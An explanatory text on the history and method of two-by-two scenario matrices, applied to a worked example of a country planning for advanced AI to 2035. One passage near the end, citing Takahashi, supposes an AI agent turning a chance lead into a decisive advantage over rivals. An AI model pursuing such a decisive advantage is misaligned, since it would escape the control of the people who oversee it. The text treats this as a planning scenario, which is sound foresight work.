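# Two-by-two scenario matrices for advanced AI futures

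## Where the two-by-two scenario matrix came from

A two-by-two scenario matrix is a planning tool that describes four possible futures. A planning team picks two things it cannot predict about a question, draws each as a line with contrasting outcomes at either end, and crosses the lines to make a grid. Each quarter of the grid represents one combination of outcomes, and the team writes a story about how each combination might come about. Oil companies, governments and wildlife agencies have used these exercises, and people now use them to think about advanced AI.

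An early example comes from Shell Française, the French arm of the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) describes how its planners, trying to look 15 years ahead around 1970, faced two large unknowns. The first was how much natural gas France would have, since gas was the only fuel that could compete with oil. The second was whether European Community policy would force France to open its oil market, where the state favoured national companies and severely limited Shell's share.

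| | France liberalises its oil market | France keeps its existing rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Gas is plentiful** | Shell can compete for more of the market, but gas takes business from oil | Shell keeps a small share of a market that gas is eating into |
| **Gas is scarce** | Shell can compete for more of a market that has little choice but oil | Oil has little competition, but French companies keep most of the sales |

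Wack's own chart carries only the labels along its edges, so the cells above spell out what each pairing implied for Shell.

A scenario is a structured account of one way the future could go, not a prediction. The focal question is the decision or worry that the exercise should inform, with its time horizon. For Shell, this was roughly how to plan its French business over 15 years. A driving force is a trend or factor outside the planner's control that affects the answer, such as the supply of gas. A critical uncertainty is a driving force that planners judge both highly important and highly uncertain. Drawn as a line, it becomes an axis, and the two contrasting outcomes at its ends are its poles.

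### Kahn's stories of nuclear war

Herman Kahn introduced scenarios to planning as a defence analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that worked largely for the military. *The man who saw the future*, Art Kleiner's 2003 profile of Wack in strategy+business, dates Kahn's first efforts to the late 1940s. They were brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons, and the screenwriter Leo Rosten suggested calling them scenarios. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, Fosbrook's 2017 dissertation based on archives, puts the start of the technique at RAND a decade later.

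RAND's analysts routinely compared thousands of weapons systems on high-speed computers. Kahn and his colleague Irwin Mann objected that such calculations deal only with "statistical uncertainty", or random variation in measurable things, and miss "real uncertainty", which arises because people hold different assumptions and want different things. Computers could not settle, for example, how to weigh civilian lives against military ones. Scenarios gave analysts a way to reason about such matters. The writer of a scenario had to explain, step by step, how a situation might come about and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along.

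Kahn left RAND in 1961 and co-founded the Hudson Institute, which brought the technique to businesses. From 1964 companies could buy its reports and seminars on the future for between $5,000 and $25,000, and IBM and Lockheed were among the first clients. A study of the "corporate environment" that began in December 1969 drew nearly 100 multinational sponsors. Accounts differ on how much Hudson relied on computers. According to Kleiner, Kahn's method had become an assortment of dozens of forecasts, many of them produced by mainframe computers. Fosbrook, who worked through Hudson's papers, describes an institute that preferred narrative to computing and set out its alternative worlds in large charts, which Kahn talked through quickly. Fosbrook's account seems safer to rely on because it draws on the institute's archive. In both accounts, Hudson's product was closer to a catalogue of possible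 futures than to a set of four arranged in a grid.

A similar practice developed in France at the same time, in the work of Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel. Wilkinson and Kupers interviewed almost every surviving veteran of Shell's scenario team for their history, *Living in the Futures* (2013). They write that the Americans came to attach probabilities to their scenarios, while the French concentrated on what ought to happen. Shell's planners knew both traditions but followed neither, requiring only that a scenario be plausible.

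### Shell before the oil shock

In 1965 Shell introduced Unified Planning Machinery, a computer-driven system that planned the whole business, from the well to the petrol station, six years ahead. That year it also assigned Ted Newland, a company veteran, to think about the future. Long-range studies soon suggested that power in the oil market would shift from buyers to sellers, with abrupt changes in price. Shell then asked a dozen of its largest companies and divisions to look 15 years ahead. Pierre Wack, who worked at Shell Française, knew Kahn's approach and thought France was a good place to try it. This work produced the grid of gas supply and oil policy.

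The exercise disappointed Wack. It would have taken almost four times as much work to describe all four worlds in the detail of a normal plan. Worse, combining two obvious uncertainties gave only "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting strategic solutions", which were of little help to managers. But Wack did come away with a habit of studying uncertainties closely enough to discover which of them were not really uncertain.

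He called these predetermined elements, and used a flood as an example. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, the water will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later, and Benares two days after that. The flood is predictable because the rain has already fallen. In a scenario exercise, a predetermined element is a driving force whose course the planners treat as settled, so it is the same in every scenario.

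Wack joined Newland in London in 1971. Their first set of world oil scenarios contained four futures:

- growth continued without surprises;
- the governments of producing countries tripled their tax take;
- the world economy grew at half the expected rate;
- coal and nuclear power displaced oil.

The numbers were reasonable, but top management could not use them. So the team considered what each oil producer would want. Iran's reserves would grow for about five years and then shrink, which would give it reason to seek higher prices instead of higher output. Oil companies' plans implied that Saudi Arabia would be pumping 20 million barrels a day by 1985, but in most of the scenarios its government could not usefully spend the revenue. Wack sorted the exporters by the size of their reserves and their capacity to absorb revenue, and found that none had plenty of both, so no country had both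 enough oil to meet the expected demand and a good reason to sell it.

The six scenarios that Shell's managing directors saw in September 1972 built on this finding. They fell into two families. The first assumed that supply would be disrupted around 1975, when a price agreement with the producers was due for renegotiation, and varied the response: private enterprise, government intervention, or no solution and hence an energy crisis. The second assumed that enough energy would somehow be available, to show managers what would have to happen for their optimism to be justified. One scenario in this family, which the team called "three-miracles", required large finds in every oil province at once, although Shell's own explorers gave each province only a 30% chance. It also required producers to be willing to drain their reserves and leave the proceeds in the bank, where inflation would erode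 them. Finally, because no spare capacity would remain, there could be no wars, accidents or unexpected peaks in demand.

By 1973 the team had dropped the second family and treated the disruption as predetermined, though Wack says they did not know how soon it would come or how high prices would go. The Arab oil embargo followed that autumn. According to strategy+business, the planners had warned that oil might rise from $2 a barrel to as much as $10; by 1975 it had reached $13.

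The scenarios gave Shell good warning but had less influence on its decisions. Wack estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the 1972 scenarios. Later accounts also exaggerated the story. Fosbrook traces the legend of Wack as a corporate seer to business publishing in the late 1980s and 1990s, much of it written or ghost-written by Kleiner. Two articles by Shell insiders from 1979 and 1980 describe scenarios as a practical way to deal with uncertain oil supply, and neither mentions Wack. Whether Shell's later prosperity is evidence for scenario planning is a separate question. The 1972 and 1973 scenarios that made Shell famous branched out from a single disruption rather than from two crossed axes, and they were persuasive because of the argument that this disruption was unavoidable.

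### From SRI to the Global Business Network

A second line of work began in 1967 at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), where Willis Harman, an electrical engineer, studied "alternative futures" for education policy. His colleague Russell Rhyne divided society into up to six sectors, such as the economy, internal politics and foreign relations, and listed several possible conditions for each. He then checked the conditions in pairs and threw out contradictory combinations. This was close to morphological analysis, in which planners list the possible states of many uncertainties and remove combinations that cannot occur together.

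More than forty futures remained, extending thirty years ahead, and the group drew them as branching trees. One tree showed how open society would be, from flexible and tolerant to authoritarian and bureaucratic. Another showed how "adept" it would be, meaning how able and willing to steer its own course. The SRI group kept these on separate trees, though in hindsight they could have served as the two axes of a matrix. The futures themselves came from Rhyne's sorting, which used many more than two variables.

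People carried ideas between SRI and Shell. Wack and Newland visited Harman in the 1970s. Peter Schwartz moved from SRI to Shell and ran its scenario team in the early 1980s. In 1987 Schwartz helped found the Global Business Network (GBN), a Californian consulting firm, with Napier Collyns, a Shell planner, and Jay Ogilvy, a former philosophy professor who had worked at SRI. GBN sold scenario exercises to large corporations. Schwartz's book *The Art of the Long View* (1991), which Kleiner ghost-wrote, explained the approach to a wider audience.

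Wilkinson and Kupers, a former Shell scenario planner and a former Shell executive, write that two-by-two grids were "never core to the Shell practice" and that people associate them with the company because Schwartz promoted them at GBN. Shell's output fits their account. A two-by-two matrix yields four scenarios, but Shell's team produced six or seven at a time in the early years, commonly three by the mid-1970s, and usually two from 1989.

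### Who first crossed two axes

*The current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007), a survey of techniques, credits Wack with creating the matrix approach in the 1970s, and Schwartz and another Shell planner, Kees van der Heijden, with popularizing it. The record supports part of this. Wack did draw a grid of two uncertainties with a scenario in each cell, and it may well be the earliest. His chart is dated 1970, but *Exploring the Use of Scenarios*, a practitioners' handbook, dates the work to 1968 and adds that no notes survive to show how or why he chose those axes. The handbook also notes that his other grid was not a scenario matrix, because it classified oil-exporting countries rather than futures.

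Drawing one grid is not the same as inventing a method, though. Wack describes the French episode as a first attempt that fell short, and everything he was proud of at Shell came later. It did not involve the workshop routine that now goes with the matrix, in which a group writes driving forces on sticky notes and ranks them. Some futurists instead credit Ogilvy with the method and Schwartz with popularising it. Fosbrook finds several lines of descent for corporate scenario planning and no single founder. Grids were also common in the management consulting of the period. The Boston Consulting Group, for example, sold one that sorted a company's investments by market growth and market share.

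Wack probably drew an early scenario matrix and thought little of it, and the circle around GBN probably turned the crossing of two axes into a repeatable procedure later. It is unclear which member of that circle did so first. The matrix is commonly called "the Shell method", which is wrong, or at least badly misleading.

### Why the matrix became the default

Bishop and colleagues counted more than two dozen scenario techniques (their abstract says 23) and sorted them into eight categories. The techniques range from role playing and guided visualisation to computer models of how one event changes the odds of another. They complain that most practitioners do not know the matrix is only one of many techniques. They place it in the intuitive logics school, in which a group builds a few causal stories using judgement instead of a formal model. The main rivals to intuitive logics are an American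 school that adjusts trends with estimated probabilities and the French tradition that descends from Berger, which now has its own software.

Shell's reputation helped the matrix spread. Wilkinson and Kupers cite a US government report from the early 2000s which estimated that 85% of the scenario studies it surveyed derived from Shell's process. The consulting firm Bain also found a sudden and lasting increase in the use of scenario planning after the attacks of September 2001. Companies that wanted to use Shell's process were likely to encounter GBN's version, because GBN had published instructions for it.

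The instructions were also short. FoAM's *The Schwartz/Global Business Network Approach*, a guide from an arts and research network, says that novice facilitators can run the process easily. Futuribles' *Scenario Building*, from a French futures journal, lists speed and flexibility among the technique's hallmarks and notes that planners often use it to check whether a policy would work under a range of conditions. A group doesn't need a model, probabilities or software to produce the four scenarios, which fit on one sheet of paper.

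Users of the method acknowledge that its ease has drawbacks. FoAM finds that the resulting scenarios tend to be useful caricatures of the present more than radically imaginative futures. *Re-thinking the 2X2 scenario method* says the method's "apparent simplicity" misleads unwary users. At a 2002 gathering in London to mark thirty years of scenarios at Shell, Collyns complained that the original insights had taken years of research and many rounds of revision, but that the method had since shrunk to a three- or four-day workshop.

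In strategy+business, Kleiner, who was at that gathering, gives an example from his own practice. During the dot-com boom he helped an internet service provider imagine four futures. Three were versions of easy success. In the fourth, which they named "Gruel", venture capital for internet firms dried up. He could not get his clients to take Gruel seriously. He writes that the company might still exist if they had prepared for it.

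### Terms for futures with advanced AI

A matrix about AI has the same parts as one about French gas, but its axes and stories draw on some further vocabulary.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Transformative AI is AI whose effects on society are at least as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. AGI is defined by what a system can do rather than by its effects on society, so either could in principle arrive without the other.

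Takeoff is a period of rapidly accelerating AI progress, usually because AI does the research that improves AI. Alignment is how far an AI system pursues the aims its developers or users intend. A very capable system can be badly aligned.

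## Choosing the two uncertainties

To build a matrix, a planning team has to get from a broad worry to two lines on a sheet of paper. *How to build foresight scenarios* (2006), a blog's digest of the method, gives the usual order: agree on the issue, list the driving forces, take out the predetermined elements and reduce what remains to two axes. Spelled out in full, the steps are:

1. Set the focal question and its horizon.
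2. List the driving forces.
3. Set aside the predetermined elements.
4. Score the rest for importance and uncertainty.
5. Merge items that overlap.
6. Pick two and name their poles.

Several of these steps look clerical, but a small judgement at almost any of them can change the final pair.

### The question and its horizon

Suppose a mid-sized country wants to know how to protect its citizens' livelihoods and political voice up to 2035, by which time AI may do most cognitive work. The country uses advanced AI but does not build the strongest systems. Livelihoods means income from jobs or any other source. Political voice means citizens' influence over the government, which might weaken if the state came to depend less on their work and taxes.

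Someone with the authority to make decisions has to be responsible for the question the scenarios address. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), a review of 52 studies of scenario work, describes a comparison by Ogilvy and Smith of five exercises that GBN ran for American regions, including Flint, Michigan, and California's Central Valley. The less successful exercises generally had no clear client with the authority to decide, or could not bring in all the groups they needed. A national government can have trouble finding such a client, because a finance or labour ministry could take charge of livelihoods but few governments have a ministry for political voice. In the example, the cabinet office commissions the work because it can instruct the other departments.

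The time horizon affects every later score. A team can be fairly confident about what AI will be able to do next year, but not in 2035. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, recommend that AI companies build scenarios for several timeframes, from the next few months to several years. The same advice would suit the country, though it would mean scoring the list again for each date.

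### Listing forces and setting some aside

Guides usually offer headings to help people fill the list. *How to build foresight scenarios* uses social, economic, political and technological. For AI, Koessler and Schuett suggest technical breakthroughs (such as models that no longer make things up), the release of models for anyone to download, different approaches to regulation, relations between the United States and China, and the military use of AI.

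A team that lists forces under headings may still write down only what already worries it. In 1999 the Hart–Rudman Commission on American national security reviewed 20 earlier scenario studies of the subject. According to the European Environment Agency, all 20 tended to extrapolate current concerns and rarely covered other possibilities that could produce startling results. A team cannot score a force that no one listed, so omitting one does more damage than a bad vote later.

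Next the team removes the predetermined elements from the list of uncertainties, because they belong in all four stories. Everyone who will be looking for a first job in 2035 is already alive, so the team can roughly predict the size of the country's workforce, apart from the effect of migration. People can keep running capable AI models they have already downloaded, so the abilities of today's freely downloadable models will probably remain available.

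The country's list of settled facts should be short, though it is easy to put too much on it. Hughes (2011), in *The methodological basis for low carbon scenarios*, points out that Wack could be so sure of an oil shortage largely because he took the motives of the main actors as known and fixed. That assumption was fair in a focused study of one market, but it is much weaker in a study of a whole society over decades, with uncertain technology and many kinds of actor. A study of advanced AI to 2035 has a shorter horizon but otherwise looks more like the second case.

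Planners can also treat an uncertainty as settled because an official norm exists. *Dealing with prognostic uncertainty* (van Asselt, Mesman and van 't Klooster, 2007) draws on observations of staff at Dutch government planning agencies between 2001 and 2005. It recounts a conversation about effects on health and ecosystems that the planners understood poorly. One planner pointed out that Europe had agreed a norm, and that by using it "we have got rid of that very large uncertainty". A colleague objected that this did not solve the problem. An AI team would do the same as the first planner if it treated a newly passed AI law as settling how companies will behave in 2033.

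### Scoring the rest

Suppose the team has six uncertainties left, adapted from a UK government report on AI futures. It scores each from 1 to 5 for importance, meaning how much the outcome would affect livelihoods and political voice, and from 1 to 5 for uncertainty, meaning how unsure the team is about that outcome by 2035. It then multiplies the two scores. The scores below are illustrative and do not come from a survey or a model.

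| Item | What the team does not know | Importance | Uncertainty | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | How much cognitive work AI will be able to do | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Distribution of control | How many companies and states will control the strongest systems | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Security | How well people will protect AI systems from theft, attack and misuse | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Labour displacement | How many workers will lose their jobs to AI | 4 | 3 | 12 |
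| Global cooperation | Whether governments will agree on common rules | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Adoption | How widely employers and public bodies will use AI | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Capability and distribution of control have the highest products, so they become the two axes. But distribution's product is only one point higher than security's. If the team raised security's uncertainty from 3 to 4, as it might after news of a serious cyberattack on the morning of the workshop, security's product would rise from 15 to 20. Security would then tie with capability and replace distribution as an axis.

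If the team raised the uncertainty score for labour displacement or global cooperation by one point, to 4, that item would tie with distribution at 16. If it lowered either of distribution's scores by one point, to 3, security would take second place.

Multiplying the two scores is also a choice. If the team added them instead, capability would get 9, while distribution and security would tie at 8. Distribution beats security here only because multiplication favours two balanced scores over one high and one middling score. There is no deep justification for multiplying, since numbers on a five-point scale express only an order, and the step from 3 to 4 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. The gap between 16 and 15 therefore carries almost no information.

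Six items allow 15 pairs (6 × 5 ÷ 2), and each pair would give the country a different set of four scenarios to plan for. The team develops one pair and drops the other 14. Bishop and colleagues, who generally approve of the technique, call it "devilishly hard" to capture the uncertainties of the future in two dimensions. The scoring table makes the task look easier than it is, because a ranked list always has a top two, even when other items score almost as high.

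### Who votes, and how the votes combine

Workshop participants normally do the scoring. The UK government's facilitation worksheet for scenarios is meant for use after an earlier workshop has mapped the drivers of change. It gives groups 45 to 60 minutes to turn the critical uncertainties into axes. Koessler and Schuett list the lack of guidance on choosing and combining driving forces as a limitation of scenario analysis. They advise companies to select participants with relevant backgrounds and skills, because the result depends heavily on what the participants know.

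People's attitudes to risk, as well as their expertise, affect which uncertainties they notice. Van Asselt and colleagues describe a workshop in which 18 professional futurists split into three groups, each taking a different attitude. The first saw change as an opportunity, the second relied on careful management to keep a system within its limits, and the third worried about how easily nature could be damaged. The futurists concluded that each attitude led them to focus on some uncertainties and leave out others. They also agreed that their everyday practice matched the second attitude, which, according to the researchers, tends to neglect shocks and new kinds of risk. Senior civil servants might well share that attitude.

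No standard rule exists for combining the votes. Some facilitators give each person a few stickers to place on the items that seem most critical. Others average participants' scores or let the group talk until nobody objects.

Voting with stickers works badly when the list contains near-duplicates. If half the supporters of one idea put their stickers on "AI capability" and the other half on "speed of AI progress", both may lose to an item that fewer people support.

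Averages can hide disagreement. If five officials score how uncertain security is, the mean is 3 when all five give it a 3, but also when two give it a 1, one gives it a 3 and two give it a 5. In the second case the officials disagree sharply about whether the matter is settled, and one could reasonably take that as a sign that security is more uncertain than its average suggests.

Even the order of averaging and multiplying can affect the ranking. Suppose one official gives an item 5 for both importance and uncertainty, and another gives it 3 for both. If the team averages first and then multiplies, the item gets 4 × 4 = 16. If it multiplies first, the products are 25 and 9, which average 17. In the country's table, one point separates second place from third.

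Talking until everyone agrees can also narrow the range of futures considered. Futurists told van Asselt and colleagues that they sought consensus because the future was uncertain, and one said that the edges of the ranges disappeared in the process. The researchers found that planners mostly consulted others to settle questions, and often struggled to reach a consensus anyway.

With little effort, the country's team could have people score the uncertainties alone before they talk, show the spread of scores beside the average, and redo the ranking with each score moved up or down by one. If the top pair changes easily, the team should treat its choice as a judgement and defend it with reasons, because the table of scores is not enough to justify it.

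### Merging items that overlap

When the team uses scores instead of stickers, it could end up putting the same uncertainty on both axes, because overlapping items such as "AI capability" and "speed of AI progress" would both score highly. It needs to merge such items before it picks the pair.

Merging items can also change the ranking. Labour displacement and adoption overlap in the country's list, since workers lose jobs to AI only where some employer uses it. The team might merge them into one item, how far employers replace staff with AI. Separately they scored 12 and 9, but the merged item might score 4 for importance and 4 for uncertainty, which multiply to 16 and would tie it with distribution. A team that merges items after scoring should therefore give the merged item a new score instead of reusing one of the old ones.

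*How to build foresight scenarios* describes the aim as two "orthogonal" axes, meaning axes that can vary independently. The scores cannot show whether capability and control vary independently of each other, because the team scores each item separately.

### Naming the poles, and what makes an axis bad

FoAM's *2x2 Uncertainty*, a short guide to the technique, tells users to draw each axis between extreme poles. It also allows for a third critical uncertainty, although teams usually stop at two. The poles need enough detail for two people to agree on which one the world has reached.

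"Slow AI" and "fast AI" fail this test. One official may take "slow" to mean that progress stops tomorrow, while another takes it to mean that AI does half of all office work by 2035 instead of nearly all of it. The country could instead define one pole as AI being able to do most of the cognitive work people were paid for in 2026, at a lower cost. At the other pole, AI would help with much of that work, but people would still have to do or check most of it.

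Teams find it hard to keep extreme poles in a scenario matrix. Futurists in the Dutch agencies liked the idea of sharp breaks with the past early in a project, but as the work went on they increasingly dismissed radical outlooks as exotic, implausible or unrealistic. In one meeting of eight futurists, only one insisted that the trends of the past 30 years should be the yardstick for the next 40. The others objected, but some of them fell back on the trend when they had to defend a particular choice. In the country's matrix, colleagues are most likely to water down the pole at which AI does most cognitive work, even though that pole is the reason for holding the exercise.

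A second fault is that everyone would choose the same pole. Security has this fault because it is hard to think of a reason to prefer badly protected AI systems. An axis from "secure" to "insecure" therefore divides the grid into a good half and a bad half, and readers tend to plan for the good half, as Kleiner's clients did when they ignored "Gruel". Distribution of control works better because each pole has advantages and drawbacks. If a few foreign companies control the strongest systems, the country has little bargaining power, but regulators have only a few companies to watch. If control is widely spread, the country has more suppliers to choose from, but so does anyone who wants to do harm. This is a better reason to choose distribution over security than its one-point lead in the table.

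Teams can overcorrect for this fault by putting rival beliefs on the axes. Hughes finds that studies of deep social change often use a two-by-two matrix to set out polarised views of the world, such as trust in technology against concern for natural limits. Such a matrix includes no challenge to the views, no test of whether they are plausible and no account of how the world would come to match them. It still appears neutral because every view has a place. Schultz, Crews and Lum, who proposed a more participatory way of building scenarios, report a similar complaint, that the method produces a "flatland" of futures whose underlying ideologies nobody has examined.

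An axis should not be something the planner controls, since the planner's own decisions belong in the plan. If a country drew an axis from "generous unemployment benefits" to "no benefits", two of its four scenarios would describe its own failure to provide them.

Where this line falls depends on who is building the scenarios. The relationship between the United States and China is an outside force for a mid-sized country, but partly a choice for the American government. Koessler and Schuett list the release of downloadable models as a trend that AI companies could build into their scenarios. For any one company, only its competitors' releases are an outside force, because it decides whether to release its own models. AI adoption is also partly a choice for the mid-sized country, which decides how its schools and tax offices use AI but has much less say over private employers.

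Not every tradition accepts this rule. The French school that began with Berger and de Jouvenel put less weight on reacting to outside events and looked for where a government could push events in a better direction. That approach suits a team deciding what future it wants, whereas a matrix of outside forces helps a team test whether its plan would survive futures it did not choose. Mixing outside forces and the team's own choices in one grid makes it hard to tell whether an outcome came from luck or policy.

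The last common fault is using an effect as an axis instead of one of its causes. Labour displacement is a poor axis for a study of livelihoods, though it seems an obvious choice, because how many people lose their jobs depends on what AI can do, what it costs, who adopts it and what the law allows. An axis from "few jobs lost" to "many jobs lost" assumes the answer to the focal question without explaining how it comes about, so the stories can only describe the damage. If the axis is AI capability instead, each story has to explain how a change in what AI can do would lead to lost jobs or to new ones, and the explanation may show where the government could step in.

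The country's pair of uncertainties is reasonable on these grounds. Capability ranges from AI that still needs people for most cognitive work to AI that can do most of that work itself. Distribution of control ranges from a few foreign companies and states controlling the strongest systems to many countries, companies and public bodies running systems of similar strength.

### What one team took its axes to be

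Members of a team can choose two axes together and still disagree about what they have chosen. Van 't Klooster and van Asselt (2006) followed a scenario project at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research, a government planning agency, and describe this disagreement among its members in *Practising the scenario-axes technique*.

The study was ethnographic, meaning the researchers watched people at work instead of relying on their later accounts. It probably draws on the same fieldwork as the 2007 paper. Van Asselt and colleagues describe the routine for that paper. The two observers sat in on meetings, recorded many and transcribed the tapes. They interviewed staff, collected documents and e-mails, and made notes on phone calls and private chats. They also showed some of their observations to the futurists and recorded the response.

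Textbooks treat the axes as the backbone of the exercise, meaning that they determine how the four worlds differ and each story has to follow from its corner of the grid. Some people in the project saw them this way. Others treated them as a foundation (a shared starting point for further ideas) or as scaffolding to remove once the stories no longer needed it. According to the European Environment Agency's summary of the study, the three interpretations contradicted one another and the team never reached a consensus. The team still produced several publications, which treated the axes in different ways.

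The disagreement was about what the axes were for, which is harder to spot than a disagreement over which two to pick. It would have practical consequences for the country. Suppose a writer sets a story in the corner where a few companies control the strongest AI, and finds that the most convincing plot has control spreading to many others by 2033. Two people who voted for the same axes could disagree about whether the writer should change the plot. Someone who treats the axes as a fixed structure for the story would say yes, while someone who treats them as an aid for starting it would see nothing wrong with the plot.

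The study covers one Dutch project, and van Asselt and colleagues do not claim that Dutch practice is representative. It also has no comparison team that did agree, so we cannot tell whether the confusion made the scenarios worse. But the team finished its work without a shared basis of understanding, which undercuts the common assumption in the case literature that a team needs consensus on its axes to have that shared basis.

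### Whether the argument is the main benefit

Defenders of the method can grant that the scores are rough and that people read the axes differently, but still answer that a team benefits from arguing about the axes rather than from the pair it picks. An official who wants labour displacement as an axis and an official who wants control of AI may discover that one has been planning for lost incomes and the other for lost influence, which they might not have found out in an ordinary meeting.

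This view has some support. Hughes notes that some writers on scenarios value what people learn from the process more than the reliability of the scenarios. He describes the Mont Fleur exercise, held during South Africa's transition from apartheid, in which politicians, activists, academics and business people from across the political spectrum discussed what might happen between 1992 and 2002. Adam Kahane, a former Shell planner, facilitated the discussions. The participants had to persuade one another that each story was plausible, and were supposed to leave their positions and values out of it. They still differed substantially on some details, but found much common ground on the broad conditions for success.

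Mont Fleur is weaker evidence for the value of arguing over axes, though, because its participants debated what would follow from particular events and political decisions, which is closer to arguing about the stories. Hughes also says that the purpose of a scenario process is unclear if it does not contribute in some way to better decisions, so a lively dispute over axes would not be enough if every department's plans stayed the same.

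If the argument over the axes is what matters, as the reply holds, a team should give it plenty of time and record who disagreed and why. A team that spends an hour choosing the axes and then draws a grid showing only the winning pair does neither. The country's officials could at least write down that security lost by one point, and who thought it should have won.

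## Crossing two uncertainties into four worlds

Crossing the axes is the quickest step in the method. In *A Scenario-based Approach to Strategic Planning*, Wulf, Brands and Meißner (2011) describe this step for European airlines such as Lufthansa and Air France-KLM. One axis ran from a protected European market to an open one, and the other from passengers who care less about price to passengers who care more. In the scenario they named "Europe under Siege", the market is open and passengers care less about price, so foreign airlines would attack the home market while customers paid more for flights. Wulf and colleagues write that placing the axes generates the four scenarios "automatically", but this is true only if each end of one axis can occur with each end of the other.

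The mid-sized country's axes are AI capability and control of AI, with the poles its team has already defined. For short, capability either "takes off" or "slows", and control is either "concentrated" or "dispersed". A takeoff also requires progress to accelerate rapidly on the way to the higher pole. Crossing the axes gives four worlds:

- Concentrated takeoff: the country buys most of its cognitive work from a few foreign suppliers.
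- Dispersed takeoff: the country's own companies and public bodies can run such systems, and so can criminals.
- Concentrated slowdown: people keep most of their work but depend on tools from a few foreign suppliers.
- Dispersed slowdown: people keep most of their work and can choose among many suppliers.

The two poles of an axis should also exclude each other and together cover every possibility. Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues (2024), in *N-factorial scenarios*, argue that scenario axes commonly fail this test. They criticize a matrix about digital technology by Bodrožić and Adler. One of its axes runs from laissez-faire government to a state that actively builds new systems, which leaves out socialist central planning. The other sets the management of business processes against management through community and collaboration, but a firm could do both or neither. Roth and colleagues turn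 each of the four poles into a separate yes-or-no question, which gives 16 combinations instead of four.

Few teams would want to write 16 stories. An easier fix is to split each axis in two at a stated point. The country could count control as concentrated if no more than five companies and states run systems that nobody else can match, and as dispersed otherwise. It could also count steady progress as a takeoff if it reaches the same level of capability, since workers would feel the result either way. Every future then falls in one of the four corners, and their probabilities add up to one.

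### What kind of independence the method needs

Guides often call for independent axes, but they mean different things by "independent". A page from Mutomorro, a consultancy, calls for forces that "aren't directly correlated with each other", while one of its templates warns against choosing two uncertainties where one drives the other. The method depends more on a third requirement than on either of these.

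A combination is logically compatible if it does not contradict itself. Suppose one axis ran from a single AI supplier to many, and the other from no competition among suppliers to fierce competition. The corner with a single supplier and fierce competition could not exist, because a single supplier has no one to compete with.

Two axes are causally independent if neither outcome affects the other. An example from the United Nations Development Programme crosses the pace of technology adoption with social cohesion. Its corner for fast adoption and low cohesion is "a fragmented world of tech elites and marginalized communities", which suggests that fast adoption helped cause the fragmentation. These axes are probably not causally independent, but all four corners are possible.

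Two uncertainties are statistically independent if learning how one turned out would not change the probability of each outcome for the other. For the country's two uncertainties to be independent, control would have to be as likely to end up concentrated after a takeoff as after a slowdown.

Causal links usually produce correlations, but either can exist without the other. Expensive computer chips might both slow progress and drive small developers out of business. A slowdown and concentrated control would then tend to occur together, although neither had caused the other. Causal influences can also cancel out. If a takeoff helped the leading companies pull away, and expensive chips favoured them by the same amount in a slowdown, control would be equally likely to be concentrated in both cases, so the correlation would be zero despite the causal links.

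The method needs two kinds of independence, logical compatibility and a believable route to each corner, but not the other two. Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019), in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems*, explain that intuitive logics explores the limits of what is possible without regard to probability. In their account, a group negotiates what counts as plausible, in the sense of broadly reasonable, so whether a corner is kept can depend on who is in the group.

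A causal link between the axes can even help, because it gives the writer something to explain. In the airline example, an open market might bring in cheap foreign competitors and lead passengers to shop around. The writer of "Europe under Siege" would then have to explain why passengers came to care less about price anyway. Wulf and colleagues have the project leader check each causal link in the diagram behind the stories. An implausible link, such as higher taxes on venture capital firms leading to heavy investment in biotech start-ups, would discredit the whole exercise.

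Statistical independence becomes necessary when someone estimates the two axes separately and multiplies the results. Treating the four corners as equally likely also requires even odds on each axis. Wulf and colleagues describe the scenarios of the qualitative school as "all being equally probable", which is a much stronger claim than saying probability is irrelevant. The country's axes show how inaccurate the assumption of equal probability can be.

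### The corner probabilities

A takeoff and concentrated control plausibly go together. Suppose rivals always need six months to catch up with the leading developer. If AI ability, by whatever measure, doubles every year, the leader's AI stays about 1.4 times as capable as its rivals'. If it doubles every month, the leader's AI stays 64 times as capable.

A temporary lead could also become permanent. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2018) considers an AI agent (a system that acts on its own) that gains a large advantage by chance. The agent might make that advantage decisive before the others catch up.

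But Takahashi gives a reason to doubt that small leads grow this way. Many problems become harder so quickly as they get larger that extra computing power brings only logarithmic gains, so each doubling adds about the same modest benefit. An agent would need an overwhelming advantage in predicting its rivals, rather than a slight one, to reliably fend off their attacks.

Suppose the country's team weighs these arguments and settles on three illustrative values. The probability of a takeoff is 0.5. The probability of concentrated control is 0.8 given a takeoff and 0.3 given a slowdown. Multiplying along each path gives the probability of each of the four corners.

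| World | Calculation | Probability | If the axes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated takeoff | 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.275 |
| Dispersed takeoff | 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.225 |
| Concentrated slowdown | 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.275 |
| Dispersed slowdown | 0.5 × 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.225 |

The last column keeps the overall probability of each pole but treats the axes as independent. Control is concentrated with probability 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55, so concentrated takeoff would have probability 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275. A team that multiplied the separate estimates would understate the probability of that world by almost a third and make dispersed takeoff look more than twice as likely as the team's own beliefs imply.

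The correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes is the gap between the joint probability and the independent one, divided by a term that keeps the result between −1 and 1:

(0.40 − 0.275) ÷ √(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.55 × 0.45) = 0.125 ÷ 0.249 ≈ 0.50

A correlation of 0.5 is substantial, but the two mixed corners, dispersed takeoff and concentrated slowdown, still hold a quarter of the probability. These figures are also sensitive to the inputs. If the team lowered the probability of concentrated control after a takeoff from 0.8 to 0.6, the probability of dispersed takeoff would double to 0.20 and the correlation would fall to about 0.3.

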